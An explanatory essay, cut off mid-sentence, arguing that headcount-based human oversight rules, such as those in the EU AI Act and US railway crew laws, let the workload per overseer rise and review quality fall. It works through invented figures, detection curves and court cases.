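# Why headcount-based human oversight mandates invite rising volume per overseer

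## What a headcount rule counts and what it leaves open

A human oversight mandate is a legal duty to keep a person in charge of work that machines or other staff mostly carry out. Such duties exist in railways, driverless transport, law, insurance, banking and, more recently, artificial intelligence. This person, the overseer, may supervise the work as it runs, approve its results or answer for them afterwards. Many mandates fix how many overseers a firm must have but not how much work each may cover.

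Norwick, an invented firm, uses software to sort job applications for employers. The law requires it to keep one qualified supervisor on duty whenever the software runs, with power to reverse any result. In its first year, Norwick handles 240 applications in an eight-hour day, so the supervisor can give each one about two minutes. Then the software gets faster, more employers sign up, and the volume rises to 2,400 a day. Norwick still complies with the law, though its one supervisor on duty now has only twelve seconds per application.

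Volume per overseer (output divided by the number of overseers on duty) has risen tenfold. Review time per item (the overseer's working time divided by the number of items covered) has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The employment floor (the least human labour a firm can employ and still comply) is still one person on duty.

### Five forms of rule

Norwick's country chose a headcount rule. It could have chosen any of four other forms, and they come apart as soon as output doubles.

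| Form of rule | What it fixes | Norwick's version | What Norwick must add when 240 applications a day become 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount rule | A number of people per firm, site, shift or vehicle, with no limit on the work each covers | One supervisor on duty | Nothing |
| Ratio rule | The number of overseers relative to the amount of work | One supervisor for every three running copies of the software | One supervisor if three copies become six; nobody if each copy runs twice as fast |
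| Volume cap | The most work one overseer may handle in a period | At most 240 applications per supervisor per day | One supervisor |
| Per-item rule | A person must review or sign every item, usually with no minimum time for each | A supervisor signs every result | 240 more signatures, perhaps from the same supervisor |
| Adequacy standard | Staffing or review must be sufficient or meaningful, as a regulator or court judges case by case | "Sufficient" supervision | Whatever the regulator or court would accept |

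The ratio rule can fail to limit a supervisor's load because it ties staffing to a proxy for work. Here the proxy is the number of running copies of a program, and in China's ratio of one remote operator to three driverless vehicles, it is the number of vehicles. Staffing keeps pace with output if the proxy does too, but if the firm gets more output from each copy, the supervisor's load rises while the ratio still holds. A volume cap avoids this by applying to the output itself, but someone has to define an "application", and a firm under pressure will look for ways to bundle two into one.

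A per-item rule lets the firm absorb growth by shortening each review, until Norwick's supervisor cannot click any faster. The rule can seem the strictest of the five because every item needs a human signature, but signing takes only a second or two. The adequacy standard is harder to rank. A demanding regulator could make it tighter than any cap, but it has little effect if the regulator never visits, and the firm may not know which kind of regulator it has until something goes wrong.

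### The counted unit

Every headcount rule requires a certain number of people for each counted unit, such as a company, site, shift or train. The choice of unit determines which kinds of growth create new jobs.

A rule that requires one overseer per firm doesn't require more as the firm grows in ordinary ways. Norwick could open offices in ten cities and keep its single overseer. If it bought a rival under the same rule, the merged company would need one overseer instead of the two required before the merger.

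A rule requiring one supervisor per shift works differently, because the number of supervisors depends on operating hours. Norwick must find a second supervisor if it runs the software through the evening and a third if it runs all night, but it needs no one extra if the software processes twice as much between nine and five. A firm choosing between longer hours and faster machines therefore has a reason to prefer faster machines, though how strong a reason depends on wages.

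Among headcount rules, a rule requiring one driver per vehicle comes closest to tracking output. A haulier with ten lorries that buys ten more needs ten more drivers. As long as lorries stay the same size and cover the same distance, this headcount rule works just like a ratio rule. But the haulier can still move more freight per driver by using bigger lorries or keeping them on the road for more of each driver's shift. Whatever unit a rule counts, it keeps volume per overseer steady only while output per unit is steady, and the firm usually decides output per unit.

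### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write human oversight into general AI law, and most of its oversight provisions are not headcount rules. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 places duties on the provider, which builds the system, and Article 26 on the deployer, which uses it and is the role Norwick would have.

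The European Commission's *Article 14* (official online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Nearly all of this takes time, but the article does not specify how much.

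Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The standard is adequacy, and neither paragraph gives a number of decisions per person. A regulator could well argue that a supervisor with twelve seconds per application lacks "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee anything effectively at that speed, but it would have to argue this case by case.

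Some lawyers see a larger gap in the Act. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a close legal reading from In Principle, points out that Article 26(2), taken literally, specifies who should oversee a system but not whether or when anyone must. It still concludes that deployers have a duty to apply oversight measures, because Article 26(1) requires them to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. The Commission seems to agree, since its draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

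By the same reasoning, a provider could set a private volume cap by writing a maximum caseload into its instructions, which the deployer would then arguably have to respect. Neither article requires a provider to do so, and a company selling speed has little reason to volunteer. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, found it unclear how the draft law's intensive oversight duties could fit applications that firms build to save money through autonomous decisions.

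Article 14(5) is the only provision in the Act that sets a number of overseers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. In the table's terms, this is a per-item rule with two signatures. It rules out a fully automatic decision, and In Principle reads it as the only provision in the Act that expressly requires a human in each decision. But it sets no minimum time, so the same two people may confirm fifty matches in a day or five thousand. Union or national law can also lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

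National guidance has not supplied the missing number either. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, asks in a non-binding guide for "human presence at some point in the process". For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high. It concedes, however, that high volume often makes it impossible to intervene in every action. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of public aid for families, and an official reviews the proposals one by one. The guide gives no figure for how many families one official can handle.

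### When the duties start

None of these provisions applies yet. They were due to take effect for systems like Norwick's on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force a week before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The wording of both articles is unchanged, although the Commission may limit Article 14 for the Annex I products where product law already gives equal protection.

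The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. A standard on oversight could in principle address workload, as could the guidelines that the Commission has to write on both articles. The Act's text gives no number, but these documents may still supply one.

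The duties will apply to a system that was on the market before they start only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amending law's preamble that once one unit of a model is lawfully on the market, later units of the same model share the exemption. Norwick could therefore go from three copies of an unchanged program to thirty without coming under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030.

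### Why legislators count people

Headcount rules are popular despite leaving so much open, and the plainest reason is that anyone can check compliance. An inspector at Norwick needs only the duty rota and a look round the office. Checking whether the supervisor really reviews anything is harder. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that proving an overseer relied too much on the machine requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions. A headcount can go on a simple checklist, which is at one end of the range of possible Article 14 tests described in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). At the other end are resource-intensive experiments.

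A headcount rule also spares legislators from having to measure work. To cap volume for Norwick, they would have to decide whether a one-page application counts the same as a thirty-page one, and whether the limit should change when the software improves. In the AI Act, they would also have to set limits for exam marking and medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. No single unit of workload would fit them all. Where the drafters of Article 14 wanted a firm figure, they specified a number of people.

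Bargaining is probably a reason too, though this is more inferred than documented. If one side wants one person and the other wants three, they can settle on two, and each can later check whether the other has kept the deal. A standard such as "adequate review" gives them no number to compromise on. Under a headcount such as the US two-person train crew rule, the union also gets a definite number of jobs now, and the employer keeps whatever growth in output it can get from the same crew. That bargain can look fair when it is made, particularly if output per crew has been flat for years and neither side expects it to change.

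### Weaker oversight and a shrinking floor

When output per counted unit rises, a headcount rule is open to two separate complaints. One is that oversight weakens, because each item gets less attention and errors that a person would once have caught go through. The other is that the rule guarantees fewer jobs relative to output, such as one for every 2,400 applications where it once guaranteed one for every 240. Both seem to happen together at Norwick, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur alone and they need different evidence.

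Oversight can be poor even when no jobs are lost. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines oversight as the active involvement of "at least one human operator", but warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes. It cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers. The radiologists deferred to the AI without any increase in their caseload. A firm could therefore hire a supervisor for every 240 applications, keep the employment floor in proportion to output, and still catch very few errors.

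The floor can also shrink while oversight remains effective. Say Norwick's new software makes fewer mistakes and picks out the 200 applications a day that are hard to decide. The supervisor spends more than two minutes on each of those and lets the other 2,200 pass. If the software sorts well, applicants may be better protected than they were in the first year, when the supervisor spent two minutes on every application. But there is still only one supervisor's job, while the first year's ratio of supervisors to applications would have required ten.

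## The arithmetic of fixed staff and rising output

Under a headcount rule, a firm's oversight bill depends on how long each counted unit runs, whatever amount of work goes through it. Suppose the rule requires N overseers on duty and each earns w an hour. The firm pays wN every hour. If it turns out Y items in that hour, then:

- oversight cost per item = wN / Y
- review time per item = N / Y hours

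The oversight time and oversight cost per item both fall towards zero as Y grows, and in the same proportion, because the cost is the time multiplied by the wage. At a given wage, the firm can't cut its oversight cost per item without cutting the time an overseer has for each item.

Processing one more item adds nothing to a firm's oversight bill, while hiring an overseer beyond the required number adds w an hour. A firm that grows by pushing more items through each counted unit therefore pays less per item than a rival that grows by adding units, and it can charge less. How much this matters depends on the firm's other costs. If each item earns $500 and oversight takes $1 of it, the firm has little reason to redesign its business to save the dollar. The incentive is strongest where items are cheap and numerous.

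*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers one reason why output would grow: computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while checking stays expensive because experts are scarce and mistakes take time to surface. It predicts that firms will respond by using unverified work rather than slowing down. A headcount rule allows this as long as the firm has the required people on duty.

### An illustration: one post, 168 hours a week

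Suppose Norwick now runs its software day and night, so the law requires it to keep one supervisor's post filled for all 168 hours of the week. That takes 4.2 full-time workers at 40 hours each. At $60 an hour, the post costs $10,080 a week. (All these figures are invented.)

With 10,000 decisions a week, oversight costs about $1.01 per decision and the supervisor has about 60 seconds for each. With 160,000, the cost falls to about 6 cents and the time to under 4 seconds. The wage works out to a dollar a minute, so saving 95 cents per decision means giving each one 57 fewer seconds of attention.

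The first two doublings in volume, to 40,000 decisions a week, cut the cost per decision by 76 cents, and the next two cut it by only 19 cents. But the total cost of adding enough staff to give every decision a full minute keeps rising with volume. At 160,000 decisions a week, Norwick would need sixteen posts and would pay about $161,000 a week.

### From seconds to missed errors

Less time per decision matters only if it lets more errors through, and for that the illustration needs a detection curve, which gives the chance of finding an error after a certain time spent looking. A common choice is

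d = 1 − exp(−λt)

where d is the chance of catching an error that is there, t is the review time in minutes and λ is the speed of detection. With λ = 0.5, the average time to find an error is two minutes. A reviewer catches 39 per cent of errors in one minute, 63 per cent in two and 92 per cent in five.

The formula treats a search as a series of separate glances, each with the same small chance of success. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, traces it to a 1960 model by Krendel and Wodinsky. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the same curve to people checking AI drafts and credits Koopman's 1946 search theory.

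If 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, Norwick's single post performs as follows.

| Decisions a week | Cost per decision | Time per decision | Share of errors caught | Errors caught a week | Errors missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.01 | 60 s | 40% | 79 | 121 |
| 20,000 | $0.50 | 30 s | 22% | 89 | 311 |
| 40,000 | $0.25 | 15 s | 12% | 95 | 705 |
| 80,000 | $0.13 | 7.6 s | 6% | 98 | 1,502 |
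| 160,000 | $0.06 | 3.8 s | 3% | 99 | 3,101 |

Missed errors rise about 26-fold while volume rises 16-fold. The extra factor of 1.6 comes from lost attention, as the supervisor used to miss 60 per cent of errors and now misses 97 per cent. To keep missed errors at 121 a week, the software's error rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

The column of caught errors rises only from 79 to 99. It could never pass 101, however many decisions went through, because 168 hours of review can find only a limited number of errors at this error rate. A manager who tracks catches would see a post doing slightly better than before. Naito (2026) makes the general point in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions observe, and respond to, only the errors their reviewers detect.

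A second post would be worth more at high volume than at low. At 10,000 decisions it would catch about 48 more errors a week, at a cost of about $210 each. At 160,000 it would catch about 96 more, at $105 each. The legal requirement stays at one post as volume rises, so whether Norwick hires a second person depends on its liability for missed errors.

### How far to trust the curve

Nobody has fitted the curve to supervisors of hiring software, so applying it to them is an assumption. They read job applications, which is a different task from the visual searches the curve has been compared with. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reports that Krendel and Wodinsky's observers had nearly equal skill and were looking for a small bright spot on a plain background. The curve also roughly fits trained soldiers searching rural scenes for military targets, although their detection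 often levels off below 100 per cent even with unlimited time.

The main result doesn't depend on this exact curve. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time, missed errors must grow by more than the 16-fold rise in volume. How much more depends almost entirely on how good the one-minute review was, and firms that started with the best reviews see the largest proportional increase. With λ = 0.1, the one-minute review caught only a tenth of errors, so there was little to lose, and missed errors grow about 18-fold. With λ = 2, it caught 87 per cent, and missed errors grow about 106-fold.

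The best evidence that real reviewers behave this way comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual US examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Certain promotions cut the hours an examiner gets per application, while other pay rises do not, which let Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of time from that of experience. As examiners moved from junior to senior grades, their time per application fell by roughly half and their grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to argue. Inventors who got patents from examiners after such promotions were also less likely to win protection from the European and Japanese offices, which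 spend more on each application.

US examiners must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so they grant the application if they run out of time. An overseer who has to act to stop a machine's decision is in the same position. But patent review is slow, averaging nineteen hours per application, and halving review time is a much smaller change than cutting it sixteenfold.

Medical scans suggest that the effect of time can be small when reviews are already long. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) studied 5,191 bowel scans read by seven radiologists, who spent an average of about half an hour on each scan they judged normal. A 16 per cent longer reading time was associated with only a 1 per cent higher detection rate. The exponential curve is similarly flat at long times. The number of scans mattered separately, as radiologists confirmed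 polyps in 12.3 per cent of the first scans they read in a day and 7.6 per cent of the fifth and later ones. At one of the two hospitals, reading time did not shorten over the day, which points to fatigue rather than haste. The data are observational, and urgent cases may have been read first. If the fatigue is real, Norwick's table is too optimistic, because it is based on a supervisor who reviews the last decision of a shift as carefully as the first.

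### Naito's throughput model

The illustration compares levels of output, and Naito adds the growth over time. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

If each of Norwick's decisions needs a minute, its post can cover 10,080 a week. At 160,000 decisions a week, the supervisor has about 6 per cent of the time required.

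Proposition 1 in the paper concerns an institution that starts with spare capacity. If its load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year while its capacity grows by a fixed amount, load eventually overtakes capacity. The proof compares the logarithms of the two. The logarithm of load rises in a straight line, while the logarithm of capacity rises more and more slowly, or stays level if capacity never grows. Because load starts below capacity, the two cross exactly once.

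Hiring extra staff delays overload by surprisingly little. If load grows 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones the point at which load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate helps more, since it roughly doubles the time remaining. Hiring is a lasting remedy only if the number of reviewers grows by the same percentage as the work.

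A firm that employs only the minimum staff a headcount rule requires is the extreme case, because its capacity does not grow. If Norwick's volume grew by 30 per cent a year, it would rise from 10,000 decisions to 160,000 in about ten and a half years. If volume doubled every year, the same rise would take four years.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it can't be used to predict when a real institution will run out of reviewers. The model is meant for institutions where outsiders set the volume, such as courts and patent offices. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The paper excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload and its supervision may keep pace.

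Norwick also controls its caseload. It can turn customers away or hire, which weakens the claim that overload must come. But Norwick is paid for every decision, whereas a patent office gains little from a surge in applications. Proposition 1 holds whatever makes V grow, so it still describes a firm that chooses to expand on a fixed staff. The reason to expect that choice has to come from the falling cost per item, not from the proposition.

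Writers on AI agents have begun to describe the same limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

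### The productivity reply

A defender of the headcount rule can accept all these figures and still see no problem. Higher output per worker is higher productivity, and few people would want a law that froze it. If the machines make fewer mistakes, or flag the cases they are unsure of, then spending a minute on each decision was a waste of the supervisor's time. This is a good reply to the complaint about errors, but only to that complaint, because the same 4.2 workers would still be covering sixteen times the output.

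It also exposes a weakness in the 26-fold figure. Norwick's extra 150,000 decisions may have come from fifteen rivals that each handled 10,000 a week with its own oversight post. Together, those sixteen firms would have missed about 1,930 errors a week, while Norwick alone misses 3,100. Concentrating the work therefore adds about 1,170 missed errors a week, which Norwick could cancel by modestly improving the software, cutting its error rate from 2 per cent to 1.25 per cent. The 26-fold fall is the right test only if the additional decisions are new and each missed error does harm that nothing offsets. Naito would apply the stricter test wherever errors do severe harm, because the absolute number of serious failures is what matters there. For example, if applications to an agency triple and its error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half.

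Better tools can also make the overseer faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing the judgments that courts enter when a defendant fails to respond. Users were 6 per cent more accurate and took over 25 per cent less time on each legal requirement, which corresponds to a higher λ in the detection curve. But taking a quarter less time lets one reviewer handle only about a third more work, whereas Norwick's supervisor would need a sixteenfold rise in λ to catch 40 per cent of errors in 3.8 seconds.

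Flagging is more promising. Suppose Norwick's software flags 80 per cent of its own errors, and 80 per cent of its flags are right. At 160,000 decisions a week, it raises 3,200 flags. If the supervisor reviews only those, each gets over three minutes. On the same detection curve, Norwick misses about 1,170 errors a week instead of 3,100, which is also fewer than sixteen separate posts would miss if each spread its attention evenly.

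The two 80 per cent figures are the baseline assumptions in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme. When the simulated AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. Ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI passed, and the AI cannot detect some kinds of error however well it works. In Norwick's case, 640 of the 1,170 missed errors are in decisions that no person looks at.

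So far we have assumed that λ stays the same as errors become rarer, but there is good reason to doubt that it would. Studies of students, trained radiologists and airport screeners have found that people miss more targets when targets are scarce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing people to wait before they answer had failed to remove this effect in earlier work. In the paper's own experiments, students searched for rare letters, and mixing in known test targets helped only when they closely resembled the real ones. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a related problem with machine advice. As a mock model became more accurate, participants did better overall but became more likely to accept the targets it had marked wrongly.

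Overseers may also have less reason to try. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who can either check an AI's output or submit it unchecked, and whose pay depends on accuracy. When the AI is nearly always right, checking hardly changes the result, so only a very large reward for accuracy makes it worth the effort. In the simplest version, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate. The 26-fold fall in the error rate that would keep Norwick's count level would therefore raise that minimum 26-fold. More elaborate pay schemes based on accuracy slow the growth but can't stop it. The paper's remedy is to plant errors with known answers and pay a bonus for finding them, which keeps the reward for checking independent of how good the AI is. Real supervisors have professional pride and bosses,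 so the model probably overstates the problem, but a more accurate AI seems unlikely to give them more reason to check.

The productivity reply therefore holds only if the error rate falls enough to offset the lost attention and, if the decisions are new, the added volume too. Where the firm relies on flags, they must catch most of the serious errors, and someone must sample the unflagged decisions. The overseer must also keep looking even though there is seldom anything to find.

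The firm also has to know its error rate, which requires full checks that can't be done in 3.8 seconds. Lijo gives an example in which an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten hours to unwind. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong, but to be 95 per cent confident of that, someone must fully check 352 drafts and find no errors. A reviewer who wrongly believes the machine is ten times better than it is will save about 12 minutes a task by the clock, but lose 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. By the same statistical rule, Norwick would need about 3,800 clean checks to show that its error rate had reached 0.08 per cent. At ten minutes each, they would occupy its one post for nearly four weeks. The headcount rule doesn't require these checks, so Norwick complies at 3.8 seconds a decision whether its software errs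 2 per cent or 0.08 per cent of the time.

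## Making the counted unit bigger: train crews and train length

Norwick kept its one post and assigned it more decisions. A railway that must staff each train with a set number of crew can do the same by adding cars. Under such a rule, a train of 140 cars needs no more crew than a train of 70, and the railway needs half as many trains to move the same freight. American railways and their unions have fought over this for more than a century. Court records show what happened when one state fixed the size of the crew and another fixed the length of the train.

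### Arkansas fixes the crew

In 1907 Arkansas passed a "full-crew" law for railways with more than 50 miles of line. Any freight train of 25 cars or more had to carry an engineer, a fireman to tend the boiler, a conductor and three brakemen. The statute, reproduced in full in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago, Rock Island Pacific Railway Company v. State of Arkansas* (1911), didn't require a larger crew for longer trains, so a train of 100 cars needed the same six people as one of 25. The railway had run trains with two brakemen and argued that automatic couplers and air brakes left a third brakeman with nothing to do, but the Court upheld the law.

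The 25-car threshold gave railways a small reason to run shorter trains. A 24-car train with the usual crew of five had 4.8 cars per crew member, while a 25-car train, which needed a sixth, had 4.2. But from 29 cars upwards the ratio was higher than at 24, and it rose with every further car. A railway with 1,400 cars to move would have needed at least the following crews.

| Cars per train | Trains | Crew places the law required | Cars per crew member |
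|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56 | 336 | 4.2 |
| 70 | 20 | 120 | 11.7 |
| 140 | 10 | 60 | 23.3 |

The Missouri Pacific later challenged the law, arguing that railways had changed since 1907. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas read 1,900 pages of testimony for its ruling in *Missouri Pac. R. v. Norwood* (1935), which the Supreme Court affirmed two years before it was published. The company wanted to run fewer, faster trains that each carried more. Its engines had nearly doubled in power and weight, and running speeds had risen from about 30 to 45 miles an hour. Older air brakes had worked well only on trains of up to 40 or 50 cars, so the company fitted a valve that could handle longer trains. It also lengthened sidings until 300 of them could each hold 75 cars or more.

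The court found that bigger and faster trains had reduced the number of brakemen relative to the freight they hauled. Yet the third brakeman required by law became slightly more expensive relative to revenue, as wages rose and hours got shorter. He cost the company $76,980 in 1908 and $277,975 in 1929, or about 0.6 and 0.7 per cent of its Arkansas freight revenue. Neither percentage is exact, because the first uses revenue for 1907 and 1929 was an exceptionally busy year.

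It is harder to say whether oversight got worse. Much of a brakeman's work was inspection. While the train ran, brakemen watched for shifting loads, dragging equipment and smoke from overheated axle bearings. At stops they went along both sides of the train, checking the bearings, brakes and couplings. Trains ran faster and stopped less often, so brakemen had fewer chances to make these checks. The railway had also stopped regularly stationing a brakeman in the middle of the train to pass signals and keep watch. The court thought longer, heavier and faster trains had partly offset the company's safety improvements. Injuries to trainmen from violent jolts had risen relative to the number employed.

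But derailments had fallen by about 80 per cent, and trains broke apart about half as often. Reported cases of overheated bearings fell from 2,881 in 1926 to 1,099 in 1931, after materials improved and maintenance became more systematic. The court said nobody could even guess how much of the reduction in accidents was due to the third brakeman. It upheld the law because he was still useful and his cost had not become excessive. On this record, the legally required workforce shrank relative to freight while most measures of safety improved.

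### Arizona fixes the train

Arizona's 1912 law limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. It didn't set the crew size, but if a railway puts the same crew on every train, a limit on cars per train also limits cars per crew member. More traffic then means more trains and more jobs. In the 1,400-car example, a 70-car limit would have kept the crew requirement from falling below 120.

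The U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) records that the train-length limit made the Southern Pacific run 4,304 more freight trains in Arizona in 1938 than it would otherwise have needed. This was an increase of 30.08 per cent, from about 14,300 trains to 18,600. Without the limit, the railway could have run longer trains with the same crews and cut its freight crew trips in the state by 23 per cent. Complying with the limit cost the two railways that crossed Arizona about $1 million a year, including the cost of additional locomotives and delays as well as labour.

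The limit clearly kept trains shorter, because the Southern Pacific ran longer ones wherever it could. On its comparable route through Utah and Nevada, between 66 and 85 per cent of freight trains in 1939 had more than 70 cars. Some American railways ran trains of 125 to 160 cars. When federal regulators suspended state train limits during the Second World War, partly to save manpower, the Southern Pacific could not take full advantage. After decades under the limit, it lacked suitable engines and its Arizona sidings were too short.

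Arizona defended its law as a safety measure. Freight cars are loosely coupled, so each moves a few inches before it pulls or pushes the next. The combined movement, called slack, can jolt the rear of a train hard enough to injure people in the caboose. At seven inches per coupling, the top of the range in the trial record, a 70-car train has about 40 feet of slack and a 160-car train has more than 90.

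The trial judge accepted that slack was dangerous but found that shorter trains caused more accidents than they prevented. Shorter trains meant more trains, and so more collisions, particularly at road crossings, where 1,398 people died across the country in 1939. Slack killed three railway employees that year and injured 396. The Supreme Court agreed that the law brought "at most slight and dubious advantage, if any" in safety, and held that this could not justify the burden on interstate trade.

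The accident figures support that conclusion less firmly than the Court suggested. Between 1930 and 1940, freight operations killed or injured 10.03 employees per million train-miles in Arizona, against 7.97 in New Mexico, which had no train-length limit. Per hundred million car-miles, the figures were 18.10 and 12.84. These rates imply an average train of about 55 cars in Arizona and 62 in New Mexico. If the number of trains had caused the whole difference per car-mile, the two states would have had the same casualty rate per train-mile, but Arizona's was 26 per cent higher. The number of trains explains only about a third of the difference per car-mile. Terrain or yard work might account for the rest.

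Justice Hugo Black dissented, pointing out that the trial judge had adopted findings submitted by the railway. He thought the evidence could equally have supported the opposite result, and that legislatures should be the ones to weigh slack injuries against crossing deaths. A US Senate committee had weighed them in 1937 and unanimously recommended a national 70-car limit. The Senate passed the bill, but it never got out of committee in the House. Black also argued that the "burden" on trade was only the cost of running shorter trains, since nobody had shown that the limit would slow the movement of goods if a railway spent enough.

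Arizona relied heavily on the Arkansas cases, so the Court had to explain why a state could regulate crew size but not train length. It reasoned that a full-crew law adds to a railway's costs without interfering with the movement of its trains, because the railway can pick up the extra crew members at the state line and drop them off on the way out. Arizona's law made railways break up long trains and reassemble them, and because suitable yards were far apart, it often determined the length of passenger trains from Los Angeles to El Paso. The crew law survived because it did not restrict the movement of freight, but for the same reason it could not stop railways from making each crew member cover more cars.

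The Court objected to a patchwork of state limits on train length, but said that Congress could set a national one. A patchwork was a real prospect, because state legislators had introduced 164 bills to limit train length since 1920, with proposed maximums for freight trains ranging from 50 to 125 cars. Only three had passed, and courts had already thrown out two of those.

### The crew laws go back to court

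By the 1960s diesel engines had replaced steam, and firemen no longer had a fire to tend, but a 1937 agreement between railways and unions had kept them on diesels. In 1963, to avert a national strike, Congress sent the dispute over crew sizes to arbitration. The arbitrators concluded that most freight and yard crews could do without a fireman, and they allowed substantial cuts. Arkansas's full-crew law blocked these cuts in that state, so the railways sued again.

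They won at first. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas described the six-person rule as the most demanding in the country. Six other states had full-crew requirements for freight trains on the road, but only Indiana required as many as six people, and only on longer trains. A crew law can therefore take some account of length. The same railways ran smaller crews in every state bordering Arkansas.

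The state and the unions also argued that Arkansas could keep the law as economic legislation even if it no longer made trains safer. The judges declined to consider this argument because earlier courts had treated the law only as a safety measure. The courts therefore regarded any jobs it protected as a by-product.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Firemen v. Chicago, R. I. & P. R. Co* (1968) reversed the decision, in an opinion by Black, who had dissented in 1945. He found that the evidence on safety was mixed and that judges should not resolve it against the legislature. Accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 as crews shrank, although nobody had shown that smaller crews caused the rise. Arkansas voters had also rejected repeal by a wide margin in 1958. The railways estimated that crew members they considered unneeded cost $7.6 million a year in wages, but admitted that the net cost was lower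 because they would have to pay engineers more to work without a fireman. Black refused to weigh these costs against the risk of death and injury.

One argument for the law was that trains had become bigger and faster, which made the crew's work more dangerous and the additional people more necessary. This is a reasonable argument for keeping six people on a train, but it applies equally well to adding a seventh on the longest trains, where the law still required only six.

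### Two people on a three-mile train

Crews didn't stay at six for long after the victory of 1968. According to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026), a federal appeals court ruling on the current crew rule, the number of people on each train fell from around five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Those two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Even if trains had grown no longer, that reduction would have multiplied the freight per crew member by about 2.5.

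Trains also got longer. Some now stretch for nearly three miles, so a conductor walking at three miles an hour needs about an hour to reach a fault at the far end. A 70-car train of the 40-foot cars common in 1931 measured a little over half a mile. With an Arkansas crew of six, each person would have covered about 470 feet of it. On a three-mile train with a crew of two, each covers about 7,900 feet, or 17 times as much. Smaller crews account for a factor of three and longer trains for a factor of nearly six. These figures compare extremes and measure length rather than freight, so they overstate the change on an ordinary train. Still, a law that kept six people on every train would have prevented the smaller crews but not the longer trains.

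Until 2024, no federal rule set a minimum train crew size. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, had proposed one in 2016, after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. In 2019 it dropped the proposal for lack of evidence and tried to override state crew laws. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The FRA then started again, and its final rule took effect on 10 June 2024.

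The rule requires two people on a train, but there are several ways round it:

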